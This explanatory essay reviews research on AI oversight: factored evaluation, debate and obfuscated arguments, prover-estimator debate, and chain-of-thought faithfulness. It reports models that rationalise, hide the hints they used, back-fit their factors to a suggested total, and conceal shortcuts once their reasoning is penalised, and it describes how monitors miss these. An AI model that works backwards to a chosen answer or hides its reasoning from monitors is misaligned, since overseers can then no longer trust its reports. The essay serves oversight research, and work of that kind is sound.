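In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested whether judges who each see one step can tell true claims from false ones. No AI took part. Evans (2020), one of the researchers, writes in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* that the goal was to learn whether such approaches are viable.

An expert on Ought's staff read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or that it was false. Either way, the expert then argued for it with a few subclaims, each backed by short quotes from the review. Another expert added quotes that counted against each step.

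Some judges saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. None of the judges saw the review itself. The 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, had 207 steps in total, and an average of 7.5 judges rated each step.

Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed. To test a step, Ought sorted the judges' percentages from lowest to highest, took the one at a chosen position, and compared it with a threshold. The results depended heavily on the position and threshold chosen. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that Ought accepted. The counts in the last three rows follow from the published rates.

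| What a step needed to pass | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly the lowest judgment above 23% | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Roughly the lowest judgment above 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Lower quartile above 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Median above 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The top row shows the best result. Treated as an audit, it caught 24 of the 25 false claims (96%) but also flagged 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought picked this setting after seeing the data, by searching for the highest recall that kept precision above 80%. An overseer has to choose the rule beforehand, and Ought found that few settings worked well. The lower-quartile rule passed half the true claims and about a third of the false ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few arguments.

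Each argument received about 32 judgments, and under the best setting a single judgment below 23% was usually enough to reject it. This strictness made sense for Ought, which cared most about not accepting false claims, but it rejects a larger share of sound arguments as they get longer. If 42% of sound arguments with about four steps pass, and the steps fail independently, then each step passes about 81% of the time. A sound argument with 20 steps would pass less than 2% of the time.

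### Did the splitting help?

Ought also ran two simpler versions. In the first, judges saw only the main claim and guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims, no better than chance, so they weren't relying on what they already knew about the films. In the second, judges saw the main claim with quotes for and against it, but no subclaims. At this version's best setting, Ought accepted 9 of 25 true claims and 2 of 26 false ones.

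That is almost as good as the result with subclaims, and Ought acknowledges that it couldn't show a difference between the two. Some judges in the version with subclaims also had more text to read. So the experiment gives some evidence that quotes help people judge a claim, but hardly any that splitting the argument into steps helps further.

Other features of the experiment make the modest result hard to generalise. The person who wrote each claim also wrote its argument, and was told to pick claims that suited a two-level argument. Many judges rated several steps of the same argument, although Ought asked them to report when they had already learned something relevant and excluded their answers in those cases. Ought intended to move on to deeper arguments and longer texts, but Wei Dai, commenting under Evans's post, could find no later results.

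### Why false claims got through

Ought examined nine false claims that passed under the lower-quartile rule (its published rates imply there were eight). Judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing for eight of the nine, and eight had a step that was still too complex. Most of the claims had both problems.

One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its four subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's political statements about Chinese history, stressed its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. Together they seem to establish the claim, but none linked the excitement to the politics, and the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic take on history. The expert arguing against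 the claim could see this gap but couldn't point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotes from the review and no quote could show that the link was missing.

In another case, quotes calling a film's activists "rich kids" and "brats" supported the claim that they were in high school. The reviewer meant that they were immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could work that out from clues such as one activist having graduated from college, but the clues were scattered and a rebuttal quote could have only 200 characters.

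The judges also leaned towards believing what they saw. On most steps their average estimate was above 50%, even when the claim was false.

A missing factor in an estimate is the same kind of gap. If separate judges check each part of the leak estimate, it's up to the judge who checks the multiplication to notice that the estimate leaves out businesses. That judge sees several reasonable statements about the city's water, much as Ought's judges saw four reasonable statements about politics and a film.

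Making the steps smaller, as Ought suggested, wouldn't reveal a missing factor. Splitting the 150 litres into kitchens, bathrooms and gardens would make each part easier to check, but the estimate would still leave out shops and factories. Ought also suggested letting the person arguing against a claim write objections in their own words, which fits this problem better. For an estimate, critics could then write "this leaves out businesses" as well as dispute each number. Someone still has to think of the businesses, which is easier for a person who knows the whole subject than for one who has seen a single line.

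### When an AI hands out the subtasks

People wrote the breakdowns in Ought's experiment, whereas Google's Gemini wrote them in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). The study's 3,957 questions resembled AI oversight work, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Gemini split each question into subtasks, answered those it was confident about and left the rest for a person. Unlike Ought's judges, each person could see the whole question. The researchers took the most common answer among three people.

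With the subtasks, these small groups got 64.5% of the questions right, compared with 62.5% for groups without help. But on questions that Gemini got wrong when it answered alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Gemini alone was right about 63% of the time, so for every 100 questions, the groups gained about seven correct answers where Gemini was already right and lost about five where it was wrong. This leaves an overseer who already has Gemini's answers worse off, because the groups' correct answers are only useful to them where Gemini is wrong.

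One reason may be that people had little left to do. On one set of questions, about cultural facts, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison of the groups doesn't establish cause and effect. Also, on two sets of questions, Gemini could search the web when it answered alone but not when it wrote the subtasks.

### Wrong, but nobody can say where

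Ought's arguments were short enough for judges to check every step. For longer ones, AI researchers hoped that a debate would lead judges to the steps worth checking. In a debate, two AIs defend opposite answers. Each round splits a claim into subclaims and moves on to one of them, until the claim is small enough for a person to judge. If an answer is false, at least one claim supporting it must be false too, so an honest opponent only has to steer the debate to that claim.

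Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tried this with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose conclusion both debaters know is wrong, but in which neither can find the mistake. They call this an obfuscated argument. It has many steps, only a few of which are bad, and the honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

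Their example from logic shows how to build one. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. The top claim is false if A is false, and the other is false if A is true. Neither debater knows whether A is true, so neither knows which claim to attack. The dishonest debater can then defend each claim in the same way with a new statement, which gives four claims with one false, then eight. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, with only one of them false.

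Another example uses very large numbers, because mathematicians can quickly test whether a number has factors but know no quick way to find them. A dishonest debater can claim that a number has no factors below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but being able to tell reliably which one would mean being able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool anyone for long, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They found no similar warning sign in the obfuscated arguments about physics.

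But sound arguments can look the same. A true answer may also need a long argument in which every step matters, and a dishonest opponent can reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two sound physics arguments and reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument expanded. At the points where the debaters finally disagreed, the biggest gap was between about 100% and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, yet Ought's judges had disagreed widely about much simpler steps.

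Barnes and Christiano also point out that experts can justifiably be 90% sure of many things without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The experts' confidence may come from seeing many similar cases. An honest expert required to write such an argument may produce a long one that doesn't reflect how they reached the answer, and may not know where it is weak.

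### What ten spot checks find

If nobody can point to the bad step, the judge can check some steps at random. If one of an argument's 100 steps is bad, ten random checks have a 10% chance of including it, and a 90% chance requires checking 90 steps. The judge also has to recognise the mistake. If judges notice 63% of the errors they look at, as Panko's students did with spreadsheets, the ten checks succeed about 6% of the time.

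Passing the checks is also only weak evidence that the argument is sound. If an overseer starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one bad step, ten checks that find nothing lower the chance of a bad step only from 50% to 47%.

Spot checks work much better when an argument can fail only through many mistakes.

| Bad steps among 100 | Chance that ten random checks include at least one |
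|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 30 | 98% |

A few wrong prices may hardly affect the total in a cost estimate that adds up 100 similar items. But an argument that needs every one of its 100 steps fails if any step is wrong, so picking the most important steps to check doesn't help.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a large argument only if random checking would find its flaws, either because the argument is not too large or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument, and that this problem limits iterated amplification as well as debate.

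### A debate scored on probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) replied with a debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the mistake. One AI, the prover, defends an answer, and the other, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

Each round starts with a claim and the probability the estimator has already given it. The prover says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims. The estimator then gives probabilities for the subclaims and for each combination of them. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim.

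The prover's reward in each round is

weight × direction × (result − estimator's probability)

The direction is +1 if the prover called the probability too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The result is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if false. In the last round, the person decides whether the claim is true. In earlier rounds, a random draw from the estimator's own probabilities for the subclaims decides it, so the estimator loses if its answers at one level don't fit its answers at the next. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The weights grow from round to round, so the estimator loses more when caught late than it gained by lying earlier.

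Suppose the prover splits a false claim into four subclaims, exactly one of them false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 75% probability and still give the main claim a probability of zero, because it can state that exactly one subclaim is false. If the prover says 75% is too low for one subclaim and a person then judges that subclaim, the prover gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 one time in four, which averages to zero. The honest side would lose an ordinary debate because it couldn't locate the mistake, but here it only has to state its uncertainty correctly.

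### What the proof guarantees

The main theorem in the original preprint had an error, which a corrected version has since fixed. It has two parts. An honest prover that knows the answers to its own subclaims, and whose breakdown is stable in a sense explained shortly, can guarantee itself an average reward of at least

1 / ρ^(d+1)

Here d is the number of levels in the breakdown and ρ measures how unstable the breakdown is. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the guaranteed reward is 1/256.

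The other part limits the reward of dishonest provers. For any prover, there is an estimator with somewhat more computing power that can hold the prover's average reward to the honest prover's guaranteed reward multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small margin. A prover that is right 60% of the time can then earn at most about 60% of that guaranteed reward. This holds even if the prover's breakdowns are unstable and full of questions that neither AI can answer.

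How much "somewhat more" means depends on the number of subclaims. The bound on the estimator's computation grows with q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This expression equals 128 for two subclaims, about 16,000 for four and over 10 billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good enough estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it requires the true answers, so in practice developers would have to find the estimator through training and hope that it comes close.

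### Arguments that don't hang by a thread

Stability limits how much doubt about the conclusion can build up from small doubts about the subclaims. A breakdown is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, in a case where two-thirds do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If that quarter is random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to be wrong. Its probability of error is four times that of each study, so ρ is 4, whether there are 12 studies or 1,200.

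When an argument needs every step, by contrast, ρ grows with the argument's length. If exactly one of 100 necessary steps is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is again certain to fail. ρ is therefore 100. The honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks as ρ grows, and here it is 1 in 10,000 with just one level.

So this kind of debate suits conclusions that rest on plenty of overlapping evidence, and works badly for chains of reasoning in which every step matters. When it fails, an honest prover with a correct but fragile argument may go unrewarded, but a dishonest one still gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical subclaims and reserving debate for messier evidence.

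They also show how to make an argument more stable by taking a vote among many pieces of evidence for each claim. This works only if the pieces are independent, which nothing in the debate checks. If they all share a mistake, a false claim can win the vote, so voting makes the method's safety depend on independence too.

When the protocol was announced, Barnes commented that she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. The proof supports her caution, because the protocol protects against bad arguments partly by giving up on some good ones. It doesn't provide a way to tell a correct long, delicate argument from an incorrect one.

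### Trying it on small models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report what they describe as the first attempt to train AIs this way. They used reading-comprehension questions about long passages, with larger AI models in place of the human judge. The training didn't work. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear improvement, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. The subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and in a published example the estimator gave nearly everything a probability of about 50%.

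Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the rewards in the theory and what the models learn in training. But their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and seem to have struggled with the reading itself. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts rather than to win the game that the theorem describes, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments. The result shows that good rules don't guarantee successful training, but we can't infer much from it about how a leading model would do.

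Debate and similar schemes remain experimental. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### Ten sound papers with one shared assumption

Much of the interest in these schemes comes from a plan to have AI systems research how to make their successors safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that the plan could go badly wrong even if the AIs aren't trying to sabotage it. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's four authors, also helped design prover-estimator debate.

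The research would have to end in an overall safety assessment, which Bowkis and colleagues define as an estimate of the probability that the next AI isn't pursuing a hidden goal. The factors in this estimate are research papers. Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles to checking the estimate piece by piece.

Some pieces of a broken-down question remain matters of judgement. A typical subtask is to decide how relevant an experiment on one specially built model is to whether a different, more capable model is hiding something. Experts may disagree about this, and splitting the question further may not produce parts with clear answers. Existing schemes assume that a person can judge each small piece correctly. Bowkis and colleagues think a breakdown is still useful if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether they are. They also expect mistakes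 to collect where reviewers are least likely to notice them, because training rewards AIs for work that people approve of. A reviewer may therefore check the step that contains an error and still miss it.

The other obstacle is combining the pieces. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next AI is safe. If the papers are independent, the risk looks low. But they may all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten are unreliable.

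Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten papers has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. Now suppose they share an assumption that would make all ten misleading if it were false. If that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten mislead is at least one in twenty. A reviewer who reads only one paper could find it careful and correctly hedged in either case, and would have no reason to look for a shared assumption.

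AI-written research may be especially prone to this, because the same model, or models with similar training, could write all of it. Human reviewers share biases too. Some links between papers are easy to spot, such as a shared technique, but others involve whole groups of papers and don't show up when a reviewer compares two at a time. In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes, but here people might release a dangerous AI based on the assessment before that happens.

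Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and safety engineering, such as diagrams that map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. They also propose having an AI replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what it found, and scoring those studies by how well another AI can use them to predict the original conclusions. Reviewers would then have fewer studies to check and combine. It would be simpler to have an AI pick out the most important existing papers, but the assessment would then depend on the AI's judgement of which papers are most important.

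## Does the breakdown an AI shows produce its answer?

Ought kept its judges from seeing a whole argument so that each piece would be small enough to check. Keeping an AI from seeing the whole question might also stop it from adjusting its estimates to suit a total it already has in mind. For example, an AI that estimates what share of a city's water leaks can't adjust the figure this way if it doesn't know what the figure is for. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether splitting questions up like this makes an AI's stated reasoning more faithful, meaning closer to what produced its answer.

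The experiment used a single model with the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, which is many generations old. But it distinguished between writing an answer as a breakdown and working out the parts independently of each other, which are easy to confuse.

### Three ways to answer 1,200 questions

The researchers took 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four collections. Two collections had questions that required several facts to answer, one covered elementary science, and one covered common misconceptions. A typical question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

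The model answered every question in three ways. In plain chain of thought, it reasoned step by step in prose. In the second method, it wrote and answered subquestions one at a time, all in one text that began with the original question. For the bands, it wrote subquestions about when each one formed, answered 1996 and 2004, and chose "yes". In the third method, the model listed the subquestions, and a fresh copy of it answered each one, given only that subquestion. A final copy then received the original question with all the sub-answers and chose an option.

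Nobody can look up a model's real reasoning, so the researchers tested how changes to the text affected the answer. They cut the reasoning off after each step and asked for an answer immediately. If the model already gave its usual answer, it probably didn't need the remaining steps. They also had a copy of the model put a mistake into one step, let the model rewrite everything after it, and counted how often the final answer changed. Finally, they biased the prompt towards a wrong answer and measured how far accuracy fell. In the samples they read, the reasoning never mentioned the bias, so a fall in accuracy meant something outside the stated reasoning had influenced the answer.

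| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a corrupted step | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy under a biased prompt, in points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Higher numbers in the second and third rows suggest more faithful reasoning, as do numbers closer to zero in the last row.

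With subquestions, a corrupted step changed the answer about three times as often, even when the model answered them all in one text. But many mistakes still had no effect on the answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that over two-thirds of the corrupted texts contained an error that should almost certainly have changed the answer. A model that relied completely on its reasoning would therefore have changed its answer about twice as often as this model did, even when it answered the subquestions separately.

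An answer can also stay the same for good reasons. A model that notices the planted mistake and corrects it in the next step scores as less faithful than one that carries the mistake through to its answer, even though an overseer would prefer the model that corrects it.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found another problem with corruption tests. Worked solutions to school arithmetic problems usually end with a line that states the answer. When Garcia corrupted the last third of such solutions, the accuracy of a small model that read them fell by 76 percentage points, but it fell by only 4 when the answer line was removed first, so the test had mostly been measuring where the answer was written. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had their model rewrite everything after the mistake, so the criticism doesn't apply exactly to their test. But prose and lists of sub-answers probably differ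 in how plainly they state the conclusion, which could explain some of the difference in the table.

### A wrong suggestion from the user

The last row of the table averages two tests with very different results. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer but asked what the model thought. In the other, the correct option was "A" in every example the model saw before the question.

| Change in accuracy, in points | No reasoning | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions answered separately |
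|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer | −16.6 | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Every example has the answer "A" | −7.1 | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

Nearly all the difference between the methods comes from the effect of the user's suggestion. Answering subquestions in one text did worse than plain chain of thought, and both did worse than answering with no reasoning. So the breakdown format did not protect the model from the suggestion. The gain came from having separate copies of the model answer the subquestions without seeing what the user thought.

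With separation, there was still a fall of 9.2 points. The copy that wrote the subquestions and the copy that made the final choice had presumably both seen the suggestion. In an estimate, separation would therefore protect the values of the factors from the suggestion, but not the choice of factors.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tested whether users' opinions swayed a model's answers. Users introduced themselves and their opinions before asking a question, and a model that ignored those opinions would have disagreed with them about half the time. The model disagreed in 4.7% of cases when it used chain of thought and 14.7% when it answered separate subquestions. The researchers discounted this improvement after reading the transcripts, because the model had probably failed to pass information about the user to the copies answering the subquestions. A copy that doesn't receive a piece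 of information will seem uninfluenced by it, whether or not the information was relevant.

None of the four collections included questions that required a numerical estimate. In a multiple-choice test, a model either switches to a suggested answer or doesn't, while an estimate can move part of the way towards a suggested number.

### Hints that reasoning models leave out

Newer models are trained to write long reasoning before they answer. Anthropic tested two of these models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers put hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

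Such averages depend heavily on the hint. Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases, but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is a problem for estimates because the most likely hidden influence on them is a helpful one, such as a roughly correct total that the model has memorized.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. Any short text leaves out most of what went on inside the model. On multi-step questions, much of the reasoning that failed a hint test counted as faithful on other measures, more than half of it in some models. The objection is even stronger for a line of four numbers, which has no room to mention an influence. An overseer who wants to know about influences should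 at least ask the AI for a reason for each factor.

Models also rationalise without any planted hint. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "yes" to a question comparing the release dates of two films, and "yes" again when the films were swapped. It gave reasoning for both answers, though at least one had to be wrong.

### A factor worked out backwards

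Anthropic researchers found a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backward from a user's answer to get one of the factors. In an article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for research on how language models work internally, they traced the signals inside the model that led to each word it wrote. The model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. It can't calculate that cosine directly, but the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. The model divided 4 by 5 and gave 0.8 as the cosine.

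With the angle in radians, the real cosine is about 0.755, so the invented factor is only 6% too high. The multiplication that follows is correct. A reader would have to compute the cosine to find anything wrong.

When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one. When they made the same change in an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model still got the right answer. They also weakened the internal signals for "4" and "5", which moved the model away from 0.8. The researchers chose these problems because they had a good idea of what they would find, so the example shows that models can work backwards but is weak evidence of how often they do.

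Other work suggests that a model's answer can be settled, or nearly settled, before the reasoning starts. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained a simple detector on the internal activity of three small models. Before a model had written a word, the detector could predict whether it would give in to a hint, and did so about as well as another AI that had read the full reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) similarly predicted a model's decision to use a tool. Interfering with the signal for that decision reversed it in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the reversed decision.

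Garcia, however, found that models settled on an answer early less than 5% of the time when writing out solutions. The type of problem may explain the difference. The models Mirtaheri and Belkin tested resisted hints most on algebra problems and least on common-sense questions. A model has to work through an algebra problem to get its one answer, but its answer to a loosely constrained question can come from something other than the written working. Estimates are often more like loosely constrained questions.

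Mirtaheri and Belkin also compared three kinds of hint: a tag in the prompt, an expert's opinion, and an earlier answer that appeared to be the model's own and that it now had to explain. The last was the most effective. An official who gets "6.6 billion litres" from an AI and then asks how it arrived at that figure puts it in much the same situation.

### Penalising what the model writes

Training can make the problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%. The number it openly discussed fell by 61%, which a reader could mistake for an improvement. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes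 in its reasoning.

Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake. According to the online essay *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the mistake affected about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and was at least the company's second such incident. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong training pressure on written reasoning.

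The same could happen with breakdowns. If a company penalised its AI for writing "I raised the leakage rate to match the expected total", the AI might stop raising the rate, or it might keep raising the rate without saying so. Someone who reads only the breakdowns would see the same improvement in both cases.

Written reasoning still helps monitors. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that monitors with access to a model's reasoning did far better than those with access to only its actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. But the newest models seem to be getting harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor its reasoning. The model can also do many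 more tasks without written reasoning. Google calls Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, though it describes the reasoning as still legible and informative. A model that can do more without written reasoning is better able to reach a total before it writes the first factor.

Davies and Bearman propose that companies report five things, including how faithful the reasoning is and how many harmful actions get past a monitor. Each has appeared in at least one leading company's reports, but none of the three companies they checked reports all five.

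A checker can miss errors even in faithful reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a model analyse computer code for security holes. Interfering with an internal signal linked to one of the model's stated steps changed more verdicts than interfering with random signals did, which is some evidence that the step affected the verdicts. But a jury of AI models marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, even though it was given the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the reference answer.

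### When a program multiplies the factors

An easy way to make sure that an AI's total follows from its factors is to have a program do the multiplication. If the AI supplies the four numbers in the leak estimate and the program multiplies them, changing the leakage rate always changes the total, so the estimate passes the corruption test.

But the test no longer reveals anything about the model, because the program would pass it even if the factors were random. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers pushed models towards wrong answers by altering their internal activity. Some of the resulting explanations had true premises but conclusions that didn't follow from them, and others had made-up premises. The program rules out the first kind of failure in the arithmetic, but a model that starts from a total can still choose the factors or values that lead to it.

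This isn't hard to do. If the population and number of days are fixed, the total depends only on the product of household use and the leakage rate. Suppose a checker accepts any household use from 120 to 160 litres, roughly the range of company averages, and any leakage rate from 15% to 22.5%, the highest in England. The AI can then justify any total from 3.9 to 7.9 billion litres with factors the checker would accept.

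Back-fitting also spoils a useful check. When an estimate built from its parts comes close to a published total, the agreement is some evidence that both are right. It isn't evidence if the AI remembered the total and picked factors to match, because the two would then agree even if the total were wrong.

People also fit breakdowns to answers they already have, and not always dishonestly. The date in AI 2027 came before the calculation that supported it. If an estimator has a total in mind and the factors give a very different one, they will naturally look for a mistake in the factors and stop looking when the two totals agree.

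### Estimating the factors blind

One test for back-fitting uses separate copies of the AI, as the 2023 experiment did. Someone asks one fresh copy how much water a person in England uses at home each day, and asks another what share of the water entering the English network leaks. Neither prompt mentions the city, the other factor or the total. The copies' answers can then replace the factors in the breakdown.

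Suppose the original breakdown used 160 litres and 22%, giving a total of 7.7 billion litres, while the blind copies give 145 litres and 19%, for a total of 6.0 billion. A difference in one factor could be chance. But if the visible factors keep differing from the blind ones in the direction that brings the total closer to a number the user had mentioned, back-fitting is more likely. One estimate with two uncertain factors can't show such a pattern, so the test needs repeated runs, preferably on several cities.

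An innocent explanation to rule out first is that the copy that saw the whole question may have known something relevant, such as that the city has very old pipes. Splitting the questions up lowered the 2023 model's accuracy by about four percentage points, and some of its subquestions made no sense without their context. The blind copies should therefore get the facts that bear on their factor, including the age of the pipes, but no total and no hint of what the user expects. The question also has to specify what the leakage is a percentage of.

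Blind copies also can't reveal a missing factor. The original AI might have left out shops and factories because including them would have moved the total too far from an answer it had already reached. Testing for that requires another fresh copy to write its own list of factors, again without seeing a total.

### Planting a total

The other approach is to supply a total on purpose and see what moves, as Anthropic's researchers did with the cosine. The tester asks for the same estimate many times, sometimes with no suggestion and sometimes with a remark that the user expects about 4 billion litres. These are some of the possible results, invented for illustration:

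| Suggested total | Litres per person per day | Share lost | Resulting total | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 20% | 6.57 billion | – |
| 4 billion | 150 | 20% | 6.57 billion | The AI ignored the suggestion |
| 4 billion | 150 | 12% | 3.94 billion | It fitted the leakage rate |
| 4 billion | 120 | 15% | 3.94 billion | It fitted both factors |
| 8.8 billion | 200, now with businesses | 20% | 8.76 billion | It restored a missing factor |

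The total alone shows whether the suggestion had an effect. Li and colleagues ran into this in a second study, where a monitor that read the reasoning could tell when a hint had changed an answer, but so could a simple rule that looked only at the answer. The factors are useful for finding out where the AI made room for the suggestion. Since the logarithms of the factors add up, the tester can divide the shift between them. For the fourth row:

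log₁₀(3.94 / 6.57) = log₁₀(120 / 150) + log₁₀(15 / 20)

−0.222 = −0.097 − 0.125

Here the leakage rate accounts for 56% of the shift and household use for 44%. If one factor accounts for most of the shift across repeated runs, it is the first one to look up, because it is either the factor the AI has the least firm evidence for or the one it predicts people are least likely to challenge.

The last row shows that a suggestion can improve an estimate. A user who expects 8.8 billion litres might lead the AI to check what it has left out. A suggestion from someone who knows the city is also evidence, and a sensible estimator would take it into account and say so. A fair test therefore uses a number the AI has no reason to trust, such as one the user calls a wild guess.

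Whatever number is chosen, the test also shows only what the AI does with a total supplied by the user, while in ordinary use the worry is about a total from the AI's own memory.

### Factors that offset each other

Repeated runs can give some evidence of whether an AI remembered a total or calculated it from the factors, because models rarely give the same answer twice. If the AI estimates each factor separately, variation in the factors should also appear in the total. Suppose that over many runs household use and the leakage rate each typically vary by about 12%, or 0.05 in log₁₀. If they vary independently, the total should typically vary by about 18%. If it varies by only 2%, the factors must be offsetting each other almost perfectly. For example, one run might give 120 litres with 25% leakage and another 160 litres with 18.75%, both of which imply a loss of 30 litres per person per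 day.

The covariance between the factors is strongly negative, as it would be if the AI had back-fitted them to a fixed total, but this doesn't prove that it did. Household use and leakage can also offset each other in a water company's accounts, as they did in Welsh Water's correction. An AI that learned from several such sets of accounts, and draws on a different one each time, would reproduce that pattern. Negative covariance is stronger evidence of back-fitting when the factors have no such connection, such as the number of schools in a city and the water each one uses.

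Changing the question slightly can also test whether the factors produce the answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness this way. A second AI reads a model's reasoning on one question and predicts the model's answer to a similar one, and the reasoning counts as faithful to the extent that it improves the predictions. For the leak estimate, the similar question could be about an otherwise identical city with 1.2 million people. Someone who believes the breakdown would predict 13.1 billion litres. If the AI instead answers 9 billion and shows 130 litres and 16%, the 150 litres and 20% weren't its real estimates of how English cities use and lose water. Predictions can only be as reliable as the AI's answers are consistent, so this test also needs several runs of each question.

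It takes less work to make back-fitting harder in the first place. The user can keep their own expectations out of the prompt and ask for the factors before anyone mentions a total. This helps less with a reasoning model, which may try several totals in reasoning the user doesn't see and then write a tidy list of factors. The breakdown in a report is the last of several stages, and Li and colleagues point out that information can get lost or distorted at each step from a model's internal activity to its raw reasoning, then to the summary a company releases and finally to the explanation a user sees.

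Using fresh copies of the AI doesn't solve the problem of memory either, because they have all had the same training. The copies aren't given the question or each other's answers, but if training left the model with a wrong figure for leakage, every copy may repeat it, and the blind factors will then match the visible ones.

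## Checking one AI's estimate against another's: results on Fermi questions

Copies of one model share the errors from their training, so an overseer who wants a second opinion might ask one or more models from other companies. That helps only if the models make different mistakes. Researchers have tested this on Fermi questions, which ask for a quantity that is impractical or impossible to work out exactly.

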